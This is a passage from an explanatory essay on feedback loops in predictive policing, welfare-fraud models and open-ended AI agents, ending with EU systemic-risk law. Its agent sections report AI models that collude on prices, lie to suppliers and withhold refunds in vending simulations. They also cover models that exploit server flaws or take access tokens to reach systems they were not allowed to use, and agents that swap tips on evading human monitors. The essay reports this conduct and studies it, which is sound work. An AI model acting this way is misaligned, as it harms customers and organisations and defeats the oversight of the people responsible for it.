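Here μ is the area's background rate, tᵢ is the time of each past incident, θ is the number of further crimes that each incident sets off on average, and ω is how quickly that effect fades. The formula has no term for how many officers were there to notice the incidents.

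### Two districts and an urn

Ensign and colleagues model the problem with one officer, two districts and an urn of coloured balls, red for district A and black for district B. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching district. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of that colour. The model makes an assumption favourable to the police, that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go.

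If both districts have the same crime rate, the share of red balls settles at a random level rather than at half. The odds of each level depend on how many balls of each colour were in the urn at the start. With one of each, every final split is equally likely. If the crime rates differ at all, the process ends with every patrol going to the district with more crime. Ensign and colleagues prove that this happens with probability 1, even when a visit finds a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B.

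A faster version of the process makes the drift easier to see. Suppose the police make 1,000 visits per round, split them evenly in the first round, and then divide each later round's visits in proportion to the crimes they recorded in the previous one.

| Round | Visits to A | Visits to B | Crimes recorded in A | Crimes recorded in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 50.0 | 55.0 |
| 2 | 476 | 524 | 47.6 | 57.6 |
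| 3 | 452 | 548 | 45.2 | 60.2 |
| 4 | 429 | 571 | 42.9 | 62.8 |
| 11 | 278 | 722 | 27.8 | 79.4 |
| 26 | 84 | 916 | 8.4 | 100.7 |
| 51 | 8 | 992 | 0.8 | 109.1 |

In round 2 the patrols match the true crime rates exactly, because the even split in round 1 produced fair records. After that the software counts the same difference again every round, so the ratio of B's visits to A's grows by 10% per round. A chance run of arrests in one district would also carry over in full to every later round, so the loop gain for that ratio is 1.

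The proof shows where the process ends but not how long it takes. The original urn keeps every record, which slows the process greatly. If it started with ten balls of each colour and followed its average course, B's share of patrols would take about 37 years of daily visits to reach 60%. Over any period that matters to a police force, luck in the first few months would affect the split of patrols more than the real difference in crime. Programs that discard old records drift faster. Ensign and colleagues trained their copy of PredPol on the previous 180 days, and with rounds of that length the process in the table would reach round 11 in about five years.

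Reports from residents weaken the feedback loop considerably. If reported and discovered incidents count equally and residents report crime accurately, B ends up with 53.6% of patrols instead of the correct 52.4%, according to the formula that Ensign and colleagues derive. But people in some areas report less than others, and few people report drug deals they took part in. The urn model also leaves out deterrence. If patrols prevent crime, a heavily patrolled district will produce fewer records, which counteracts the feedback loop.

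### Correcting the records

The remedy is to discard a share of each area's records equal to its share of police visits. If officers make 90% of their visits in A, the software ignores 90% of the crimes they discover there and 10% of those they discover in B. In round 11 of the example, it would keep 72.2% of A's 27.8 records and 27.8% of B's 79.4, leaving about 20.1 and 22.1. B would then have 10% more records than A, which is the correct difference, and the next round's patrols would return to 476 in A and 524 in B. Statisticians do something similar in surveys when they give less weight to people they were more likely to sample.

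Ensign and colleagues tested the correction in simulations based on estimated drug use in Oakland, California. When they compared the two areas with the most incidents, the uncorrected urn sent every patrol to the busier one, which should have received 56.7% of them. With the correction, the share settled near that figure. The correction also worked on their copy of PredPol and required changing only the data going in, not the program itself. The corrected forecasts were still noisy.

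A police force would need reliable logs of where its officers went. It would also need to apply the correction early, because by round 51 the eight visits to A find less than one crime on average, leaving almost nothing to reweight. If officers are quicker to search or arrest some people than others once they arrive, the adjusted records will still contain that bias.

### Oakland and Los Angeles

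The statistician Kristian Lum and William Isaac, both of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), had already demonstrated the loop in 2016, in work that Lum summarises in HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias*. They fed Oakland's drug-crime records for 2010 into PredPol's published algorithm and compared its choices with a map of where drug users probably lived, estimated from health survey data. Police had recorded about 200 times as many drug arrests in West Oakland and around International Boulevard as elsewhere, according to Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland*. The algorithm would have sent officers disproportionately to Black and Latino neighbourhoods. When the simulated officers found extra crime in the places they visited, the algorithm picked those places more and more often.

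PredPol responded to such criticism by saying that its algorithm used no data on race, The Markup (2021) reports. This does little to answer the criticism, since the urn has no data on race either. A better objection is that people do not always use drugs at home. Lum and Isaac reply in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that about 65% of the incidents were for possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home, and that the loop would appear even if their map were wrong. The simulation is good evidence of what the algorithm does with drug records, but Lum and Isaac did not test any police force's actual predictions.

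*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analysed arrests from a field trial in three Los Angeles police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day officers received a map with 20 boxes, 500 feet on each side, to patrol when they had time. Either an algorithm or a human crime analyst, selected at random, had chosen the boxes, and the officers did not know which.

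The ethnic mix of arrests did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day, across the divisions or inside the boxes. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on the algorithm's days. Brantingham and colleagues attribute this to the higher crime rate in those boxes. Arrests per crime on the algorithm's days were about the same as on the other days in two divisions and lower in the third (8.5% compared with 14.9%). Total arrests in each division stayed level or fell slightly.

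This is reassuring about one use of the algorithm, though two of the three researchers had helped to develop it. The trial used reports of burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which mostly come from victims, so it left out the police-discovered incidents that drive the feedback loop. Brantingham and colleagues say that pessimism may be warranted if a force used arrests or "discretionary crimes" instead. The trial therefore hardly contradicts the Oakland simulation on the choice of data.

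A more serious limitation is that the trial compared the algorithm with a human analyst, and both could have sent officers to the same over-policed neighbourhoods. The trial also switched between them from day to day within one division. Any records from the algorithm's patrols went into the police database that both would use later, so comparing algorithm days with analyst days could not reveal a slow build-up. The Facebook experiments had a similar limitation, because parties' posts reached both groups of users.

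### Predictive policing since PredPol

PredPol changed its name to Geolitica and closed at the end of 2023. The Markup's *predictive policing software terrible at predicting crimes* (2023) reported that SoundThinking, formerly ShotSpotter, had hired Geolitica's engineers and was buying some of its intellectual property and taking over its customers. SoundThinking now sells a patrol program called ResourceRouter, which the company's *predictive policing alternatives* contrasts with "traditional predictive policing". According to Momi, ResourceRouter includes Geolitica's software and combines crime records with local features such as vacant lots and laundromats. Those features don't change when a patrol visits, so using them should weaken the feedback loop, but the crime records can still feed it.

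Police can also act on a forecast without creating new crime records. In Newark, New Jersey, a program identified the areas where car theft was most likely, and people handed out flyers there reminding drivers to lock their cars. Car theft fell by nearly half, according to a researcher quoted by Sankin (2023), though how much of the fall the flyers caused is unclear.

Other agencies now target people rather than places. Techdirt's *predictive policing* relays a September 2026 report by 404 Media that US Border Patrol units analyse Americans' financial activity and tell local police which drivers might be worth stopping, even though the drivers are not suspected of a specific crime. If the results of those stops help to choose the next drivers, the feedback problem in the urn model will apply to individuals.

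### Predictions that change what they predict

Patrols in the urn change only the records. A prediction can also change the outcome itself, as when a bank decides that a borrower is risky and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it aims to predict. They ask what happens when a company keeps retraining its model on data that the model has affected. The process can settle at a stable point, θ*, where

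θ* = arg min_θ E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ*).

Here θ stands for the model's settings, D(θ*) is the data that arises while the model with settings θ* is in use, and ℓ is the size of the prediction error on a case Z. A stable model is the best fit to the data it helped create, so retraining on that data leaves it unchanged.

One of their examples, a biased coin, can be adapted to a bank lending to two equal-sized groups of unrealistically risky borrowers. Without the effect of the bank's predictions, 60% of one group and 40% of the other would default. But the bank uses its predictions to set interest rates, so each percentage point by which a prediction differs from 50% moves the actual default rate 0.3 points in the same direction. The bank first predicts that 60% of the riskier group will default, but 63% do. It retrains and predicts 63%, but 63.9% default. The predictions settle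 at about 64.3%, where they match the actual default rate. An accuracy test would then show no error, even though the bank's own interest rates caused 4.3 points of that rate.

Trying harder to be accurate would make things worse for these borrowers. A bank that accounted for its own influence and minimised its prediction error would predict a 75% default rate, because outcomes closer to certainty are easier to predict, and 67.5% would default. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) likewise constructs predictors that shape their own data and still match the outcomes, and asks whether such predictions have any real value.

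Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles on a stable model when the model's effect on the data is weak enough and the error measure is sufficiently smooth and curved. If the effect is too strong, the model may never settle. For example, if a crime forecast brings enough police to prevent the crime, the forecast will look wrong. The next forecast will then predict no crime, no police will be sent, and the crime will return.

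### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications for its staff to investigate. The Netherlands had good reason to be careful, because a national algorithm had helped to wrongly accuse nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw investigated the project with the city's cooperation. The main story from their investigation is the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

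The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of its investigations and treat vulnerable groups fairly. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) explains that the city also wanted to keep people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to repay the excess. The model could not work on these goals directly. Instead, it used 15 facts about an applicant, such as assets and past benefits, to predict whether an application was "investigation-worthy". It left out gender, nationality and age.

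The model learnt from 3,400 past investigations, each opened because caseworkers had found the person suspicious. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, more than half of these cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. The city admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

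When the city tested the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality about 30% more often than Dutch people, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. But whether the model was biased, and against whom, depended on the measure of bias used.

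| Measure for the original model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

On the last measure, the model was harder on Dutch applicants. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It then reweighted the training data. Cases that merited investigation counted for less if the person had a non-Western nationality and for more if the person had a Western one, while cases that did not merit investigation were weighted the opposite way. This nearly closed the nationality gap on the second measure, but according to Lighthouse Reports, it widened the gap between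 full-time parents and everyone else on the third.

The Participation Council, a 15-member committee that represents benefit recipients, had objected long before this. The city presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021 and, in response to its criticism, used fewer variables and dropped age. But in March 2022 the council called for the experiment to end, arguing that it affected fundamental rights and was "disproportionate" when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought there was "too much emotion" in the group for it ever to agree. The 3% figure is a substantial argument for the council's position, though, because when few people cheat, even a fairly accurate model will mostly flag honest ones.

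### The live pilot

The city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model over about three months in the spring and summer of 2023. A flag could now lead to an investigation with real consequences, although *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, says staff first checked whether each flagged case deserved one.

The model flagged more applications than caseworkers had, and was about as likely as they were to pick ones that deserved investigation. Its bias had also reversed, and it now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible, stopped the project, which had cost roughly €500,000 plus €35,000 for consultants. De Koning's team had wanted about another year to improve it.

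Amsterdam went back to using caseworkers, although the city's own analysis found that they also wrongly flagged women and Dutch people more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that this decision also favoured a biased process. He has a point, since nobody had tried to correct the caseworkers' bias, but that doesn't mean the city should have kept a model that was no better at the job.

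### What the pilot could and could not reveal

The model probably flagged too many applications because of its training data. Suppose a model catches 70% of the applications that need investigation and wrongly flags 30% of the rest. If half of all applications need investigation, as in the training data, it flags 50 out of 100 and is wrong about 15 of them. If only 7% need it, it flags about 33 out of 100 and is wrong about 28 of them. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the city set the score for a flag too low and could easily have raised it. The city could have found the problem without affecting anybody by scoring new applications as they arrived and taking no action on the scores.

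The reversed bias is harder to explain, which is partly why it is the pilot's most useful result. The city had tested its correction on old applications, and the correction did not carry over to new ones. Some of the reversal could be chance. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a gap of 22% would mean it wrongly flagged 98 women and 80 men. A model that treated both alike would produce a gap at least that large in about one pilot out of six. Chance would be less likely to explain the gap if the error rate were higher. Either way, the pilot was too small to measure the bias precisely, but it gave the city good reason not to trust its earlier test.

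It may also have lacked a proper comparison. The Pulitzer Center story says a human reviewed the same applications. But Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could compare the model's results only with earlier figures.

The three-month pilot was too short to test the feedback loop. The city never retrained Smart Check on the investigations the model had selected. If the model had gone into permanent use, its flags would have decided which applications got a full investigation, and those investigations would have been the obvious training data for the next version. The pilot was also too short to show whether applicants would change what they wrote on the form, or whether people entitled to benefits would stop applying for fear of an investigation.

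The best protection against the loop is to investigate some applications at random, whatever their score, so that the records include people whom neither the model nor a caseworker suspected. If the city had checked a random 5% of, say, 1,200 unflagged applications, it would have made 60 extra investigations and, at an error rate of 3%, found about two errors. It would need years of such checks to learn what the model was missing, and most of them would investigate people who had done nothing wrong, a burden Smart Check was supposed to reduce.

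## AI agents given open-ended tasks

Amsterdam's Smart Check could only flag an application or leave it unflagged. An AI agent with a web browser, an email account and some money can do much of what a person could do with them. Its user writes a goal in a sentence, such as "run this shop at a profit", and the agent decides how to pursue it.

Some omissions from an instruction are less dangerous when the agent runs on a language model. The model was trained on a great deal of text about what shopkeepers, researchers and traders are supposed to do, so it can fill many of the gaps itself, whereas the fund's selling program in 2010 had no setting for a disorderly market. But nobody can look up in advance how the model will fill those gaps, while Facebook's staff could at least check how many points a comment earned.

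Suppose a user tells an agent to "get us a table for Saturday". The agent might misread the goal and book lunch when the user wanted dinner. Or it might understand the goal, find every restaurant full, and invent a medical emergency to get a table, because the user didn't think to forbid lying.

Harm can also come from many agents that each behave tolerably. For example, 100 parties might each use an agent to find a restaurant table in a town that has 200. If every agent holds three tables while its user decides, 67 parties take all 200. The other 33 parties find nothing, and 133 tables stand empty unless the agents release them in time. Any one agent's booking log would show only slightly greedy behavior. Restaurants would probably start to demand deposits, and the agents would adapt to those.

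### The shop in Anthropic's office

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let Claude 3.7 Sonnet run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office under the name Claudius. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes Claudius's instructions, which included "Your task is to generate profits from it" and a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. Claudius could search the web, keep notes, talk to customers on Slack and set prices.

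Claudius, the AI agent that ran a small shop in Anthropic's office, lost money. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that employees goaded it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. Claudius also missed an easy profit. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost about $15 online, it said it would keep the request in mind. It once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic concluded that "we would not hire Claudius", although it was good at finding suppliers of unusual products.

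Claudius pursued profit too weakly rather than too hard. It offered Anthropic's employees a 25% discount, although they were nearly all of its customers. At that discount, a snack that costs the shop $2.40 and is priced at $3 would sell for $2.25, a loss of 15 cents. Anthropic suspected that Claudius's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests, even when they conflicted with its written goal.

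The second phase used Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, added shops in New York and London, and gave the agent better tools, including software for tracking customers. Anthropic found that weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Some of the improvement came from routine procedures, such as making the agent check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. Anthropic changed the models, tools and rules over the same period, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

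Anthropic also appointed a second agent as chief executive to supervise Claudius. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. A supervisor built on a similar model is likely to have similar weaknesses. The Decoder notes that the agents could still be manipulated and were still prone to legal errors. They were once keen to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for later delivery, until an employee pointed out that American law has banned onion futures since 1958.

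The stakes were small by design. According to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), Andon Labs had by then installed seven real vending machines at AI and related companies. AI agents made all the business decisions, while people helped with ordering and restocking for a fee. Customers at these offices enjoy trying to trick the agents, so the shops test gullibility harshly but are a poor guide to how agents would handle ordinary trade.

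### Vending-Bench

Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business. In the second version, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, each model runs the business for a simulated year and deals with dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. The score is the final account balance, averaged over five runs. The balance is a proxy for running a good business, and it does not measure whether customers and suppliers got what they were owed.

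In a multiplayer version, several agents run competing machines at the same location and can email each other. In February 2026 Andon Labs told Claude Opus 4.6 to "do whatever it takes" to maximise its bank balance after a year. Futurism reported that the agent organised a price cartel that raised bottled water to $3. It directed competitors to expensive suppliers, denied doing so several simulated months later, and sold chocolate bars at a large mark-up to rivals that had run short. In the solo test, it promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay.

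In a later run, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 operated competing vending machines on a simulated busy San Francisco street and emailed under pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* adds that Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, lied to suppliers about better offers elsewhere and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds.

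Some of these offences harm the public more than others. Customers are better off when cartel members cheat on each other by charging less. The unpaid refunds and false quotes did clearer harm because they took money from people who had dealt honestly. Unlike the pricing agents that kept prices high without communicating, these agents made explicit agreements. If human sellers had made them, the agreements would be easy to identify under existing competition law.

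The agents were still not good at business. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach a balance of about $63,000 in a year, and Opus 5's balance was around 18% of that. The comparison is rough because the estimate is for a seller without AI rivals nearby.

The experiments can't establish that newer models have shifted from giving in too easily to cheating. "Generate profits" is a milder instruction than "do whatever it takes", and the office shop had human customers who could argue back. The models in the later run also identified their setting as a simulation, and they may behave more honestly outside one. A useful follow-up would give the same model both instructions in both settings.

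An agent can be wrong about whether it is in a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. If a model behaves well only when it believes the consequences are real, it may not behave well when it mistakes a real system for a simulation.

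### A market where the first offer wins

In *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), Microsoft researchers built an artificial market to study agents that shop for people. In it, 100 customer agents looked for services such as restaurant meals among 300 business agents. Each customer agent received a request in ordinary language, searched for businesses, exchanged messages with them and paid for one offer. The researchers then compared the value customers received with the best the market could have given them.

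Some of the leading models came close to the best result when the search tool gave them good matches. They did worse when it returned longer lists, because most models still contacted only a few businesses. All the models strongly tended to accept the first offer they received, which gave response speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality.

Suppose a customer agent gets three offers and is r times as likely to choose the first as either of the others. It then chooses the first with probability r/(r + 2), which is 83% when r is 10 and 94% when r is 30. If quality does not affect the choice and the best offer is equally likely to arrive first, second or third, the customer gets the best offer a third of the time, the same as if the agent picked at random.

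Sellers would notice that AI buying agents favor fast replies. A restaurant that spends an extra second checking whether it can meet a customer's dietary needs would lose orders to one that replies at once with a vague promise. Soon every seller would have a reason to reply faster and check less, although no customer had asked for speed. Microsoft's experiment measured the agents' bias toward fast replies, but it did not run for long enough, with sellers that could adapt, to measure how sellers would respond.

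Waiting a fixed time and then shuffling the offers would remove the reward for speed. The customer's agent might still choose a poor offer because it was listed first, so shuffling protects the market better than it protects that customer. The experiment used models from 2025, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully.

Sellers could also cheat some models by hiding instructions to the customer agent in their messages. GPT-4o and two smaller open models sent these sellers all their payments, while Claude Sonnet 4 resisted. This is misuse by the seller, but the buyer's vague request gives the agent little to check such a message against.

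### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a real police website. Anthropic had given it the task of "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". The agent's instructions barred it from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

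The agent landed on a page with a form for tips. It wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area", although the website gave no description. It left the name and contact fields empty. The tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators. Anthropic thinks the model was producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal.

If that is right, the agent mistook a live police form for a practice exercise. Whoever wrote the instructions had tried to anticipate trouble, and a sensible person would probably have counted a fake murder tip as "destructive". When an agent works on a randomly chosen web page, a list of forbidden actions is always incomplete because, as with contracts, no one can foresee every situation.

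Most of the other cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) instead involved agents working around limits they ran into, which Anthropic calls "persistence". When Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a university's online tool it needed for a scientific analysis, it found a flaw in another program on the university's server and used the flaw to run commands there. Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the database without paying the fee. Other agents used link-shortening services to get around restrictions on which pages they could fetch.

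The company judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and notified the agencies involved. It turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches this behaviour.

### The Medicare data portal

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents released in Australia's parliament to reconstruct a June incident involving an OpenAI agent. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending, and the agent ran without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health statistics institute. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It found a way to make the server run commands without a password and retrieved both public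 and non-public data.

A human researcher who could not get the data would normally have applied for access or used published figures. Few people would write down a limit as obvious as "Use only what you may lawfully see." The vague task was only part of the cause. The website also had a security flaw, and OpenAI had left out safeguards that might have stopped the agent.

OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information, deleted anything or kept its access. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also said that, at that stage, no personal information was believed to have been accessed (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (2026) reports that three other government systems may have been compromised.

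In Philadelphia and in Canberra, the organisation affected learned what had happened only when the AI company told it.

| | Philadelphia tip | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acted | 18 July | 19 June |
| Company identified the incident | 28 September | By 12 August |
| Company notified the organisation | 7 October | 10 September |
| Days from action to notification | 81 | 83 |

CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) dates the police notification to 7 October, while Anthropic's note dates it to the 8th. The police called the delay "unacceptable", and Albanese used the same word about the Medicare breach. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, about four weeks after recording the incident internally. The agency took nearly 36 hours to notice the email, and the prime minister's office heard nine days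 after OpenAI sent it. The Australian government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

Finding such cases is hard partly because agents produce so many records. After its security-test incidents, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed a case from January. It then scanned 481 million, of which 9.2 million needed a closer look. A company can use such a search to identify who was affected, but the search comes far too late to interrupt a feedback loop.

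### Mostly failures of single agents

The incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI were mostly failures in which one agent affected one organisation, and anyone who read the agent's log could have seen what it did. They are not yet systemic effects, in which thousands of agents do the same thing and change how a market or institution works.

The single-agent pattern has at least one exception. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI agents made more than 15,000 edits to a little-used German wiki, where they swapped tips on cheating, hacking and avoiding human monitors. One agent could therefore build on another's discovery, though the known damage was largely limited to one website.

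The evidence for systemic harm from open-ended agents comes mainly from simulations. The real incidents show that agents sometimes cross unwritten limits and that months can pass before anyone notices. Both problems would make a harmful interaction between many agents harder to stop.

### Questions, limits and identification

The simplest safeguard is for the agent to ask when its instructions are unclear. It should ask if pL > c, where p is the chance that the user would object to an action, L is the loss if the agent takes it anyway, and c is the cost of the interruption. If p is 1% and L is $500, the expected loss is $5, so the agent should ask a question that takes $1 worth of the user's time.

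But an agent will ask only if it recognises that something is unclear, and the one in Philadelphia apparently assumed the form was part of the exercise. Somebody also has to be there to answer, and nobody was, because the agent was running in an automated test. People who get a hundred such questions a day will start to approve them unread. If L counts only the user's losses, the agent has no reason to ask about harm to anyone else, and asking may not prevent that harm anyway, since the diner who wanted a table would happily approve holding three.

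According to *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean summary of the October report, Anthropic thinks it might have avoided some failures by stating the target, the permitted actions and the network boundary. The company says it combines training with automatic checks because vague tasks come up every day in real use.

Limits on access do not depend on the agent's judgement. Without a live internet connection, the Philadelphia agent could not have sent anything, however it interpreted the form. But a research agent is much less useful without the internet. Partial limits have to be enforced outside the agent and cover the ways around them, as the link-shortening cases show. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a check that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts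 a person. A check that fast could have made the 81 days in Philadelphia irrelevant, provided it also recognised a false tip as a problem.

Spending limits work well against a single runaway agent but do little when many agents act at once. A thousand agents limited to $100 each can still spend $100,000 in the same small market on the same morning. Only a limit on their combined activity, like the proposed cap on AI traders, would prevent that.

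Identifying agents would help with the delays. If agents carried a credential that named the company responsible, a police website could reject or label their tips, and an agency that spotted a strange request would know whom to call. About half the accounts on the German wiki had names that referred to OpenAI, but anyone can type a name, so a credential needs to be hard to forge. An agent that evades other restrictions might also discard its credential. Websites would then have to treat unidentified visitors with suspicion, which would inconvenience people with good reasons to stay anonymous, including those with real information about a murder.

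### Closed economies and tests with many agents

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose designing markets for AI agents before such markets emerge by accident. They classify an agent economy by whether it was designed and by how "permeable" it is, meaning how easily money and effects pass between it and the human economy. They expect a vast and highly permeable one to form spontaneously unless someone intervenes. A less permeable one could have its own currency, so that a crash among the agents would not immediately wipe out people's savings.

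An agent economy becomes useful by buying things people want, but every purchase is also a way for harm to spread outside it. A completely closed trial is safe but leaves out the diners, riders, voters and publishers whose reactions drove most of the harm in earlier cases. Opening the trial gradually, with small sums and a few real customers, is a reasonable compromise. Project Vend did roughly this with one shop, and people's attempts to cheat the shop taught Anthropic things that a simulation might have missed. Given what happened in Anthropic's security tests, anyone who runs a closed trial should also check that it is closed.

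*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers need to study agents in groups, because agents that are safe individually can make an unsafe system. It distinguishes miscoordination, in which agents with compatible goals get in each other's way, from conflict, in which agents have opposed goals, and collusion, in which agents work together against someone else's interests. The empty restaurant tables would be mostly miscoordination, and the $3 water was collusion. The paper lists selection pressure, which rewards the agents that do best even if they use bad means, among the conditions that make such failures more likely. A company would apply this pressure if it kept only the Vending-Bench agents with the highest balances.

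Of the safeguards discussed here, only tests with many agents could reveal a harmful combination before release, and they cost little compared with an incident. Testers will have to choose which markets to try, because they cannot cover them all. If four sellers can each choose from 20 combinations of model and instructions, there are 8,855 possible markets, before anyone varies the customers or lets the sellers update their software. An obvious place to start is a market where a few aggressive agents meet many trusting ones. Tests of pricing agents also need markets full of copies of one agent.

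## Legal duties to assess systemic harm

European trading firms must stress-test their algorithms, and China has told delivery platforms not to assess riders by the "strictest algorithm". These rules each cover one industry, but two European Union laws require certain companies to look for harm to society in general. The Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 covers the largest online platforms and search engines, and part of the AI Act of 2024 covers the most capable AI models. Both laws use the term "systemic risk", but the DSA applies it to risks from a service and how people use it, while the AI Act applies it to risks from what a model can do.

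### Yearly assessments under the Digital Services Act

The DSA's strictest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Article 34 of the text published by the Council of the EU requires these services to assess their systemic risks at least once a year, and before launching any function likely to have a "critical impact" on those risks.

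The assessment has to cover illegal content, fundamental rights, elections and public debate, public security, public health, gender-based violence, the protection of minors, and people's physical and mental well-being. It also has to consider how the company's recommender system affects each of these. If the law had existed in 2018, Facebook would have had to assess how its points system affected political debate.

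*The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* calls these topics broad and ambiguous. The breadth is useful because lawmakers could hardly have named "points for angry comments" in advance. But the list leaves out competition and market stability. A platform could treat higher prices as a consumer protection problem and harm to small sellers as a limit on their freedom to conduct a business, which is a fundamental right, but it could also easily overlook both.

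Article 35 requires companies to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks they find, such as redesigning the service or testing and adapting its algorithms. Platforms must also offer a version of each recommender system that does not use profiling. This option helps individual users, but publishers will keep writing for the main ranking as long as most people use it.

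Each company has to pay for an independent audit every year, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor's opinion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If it is not "positive", the company has a month to explain how it will follow the auditor's recommendations, or why it won't. The auditor checks whether the company met its legal duties, so the company's assessment could still pass if it was careful but missed a feedback loop.

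Researchers can look for risks that the company missed. Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, national regulators approve researchers who want platform data to study systemic risks, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets the technical conditions for sharing that data. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) finds that legal, technical and organisational barriers still hinder this research. Even with full access to the data, researchers could not order a platform to run the country-by-country trials that would show how publishers adapt.

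### What platforms have reported

Platforms must publish their assessments. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), in which national regulators work with the European Commission, used the assessments of 23 platforms and two search engines in its second yearly report. The passages the report quotes from Booking.com, Apple and Temu describe what could go wrong but not how often it does. Temu, an online marketplace, wrote that traders outside the EU might not know European product law and could "inadvertently list non-compliant products". A more useful assessment would give the share of sampled products that broke the law and show whether that share fell after Temu trained its traders.

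The Board recognises the problem with engagement as a proxy measure, noting that business models aimed at maximising it can lead platforms to make design choices that increase systemic risks, including risks to minors. But it does not list harms that have occurred. The DSA also requires the Board's yearly report to identify best practices, and so far the Board has only described what platforms do, without recommending any of it.

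*Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) criticises the Board's first report as largely "a descriptive compilation of outputs". The second report is an improvement because it also takes account of risks that several independent experts reported but platforms did not. Much of the criticism still applies, however.

### Findings and fines

The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide yearly turnover. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, its first such fine, for misleading users with blue check marks, keeping an inadequate advertising archive and obstructing researchers' access to public data. None of these breaches concerned X's assessment of systemic risk. It is much easier to prove that an archive is missing information than that an assessment is inadequate.

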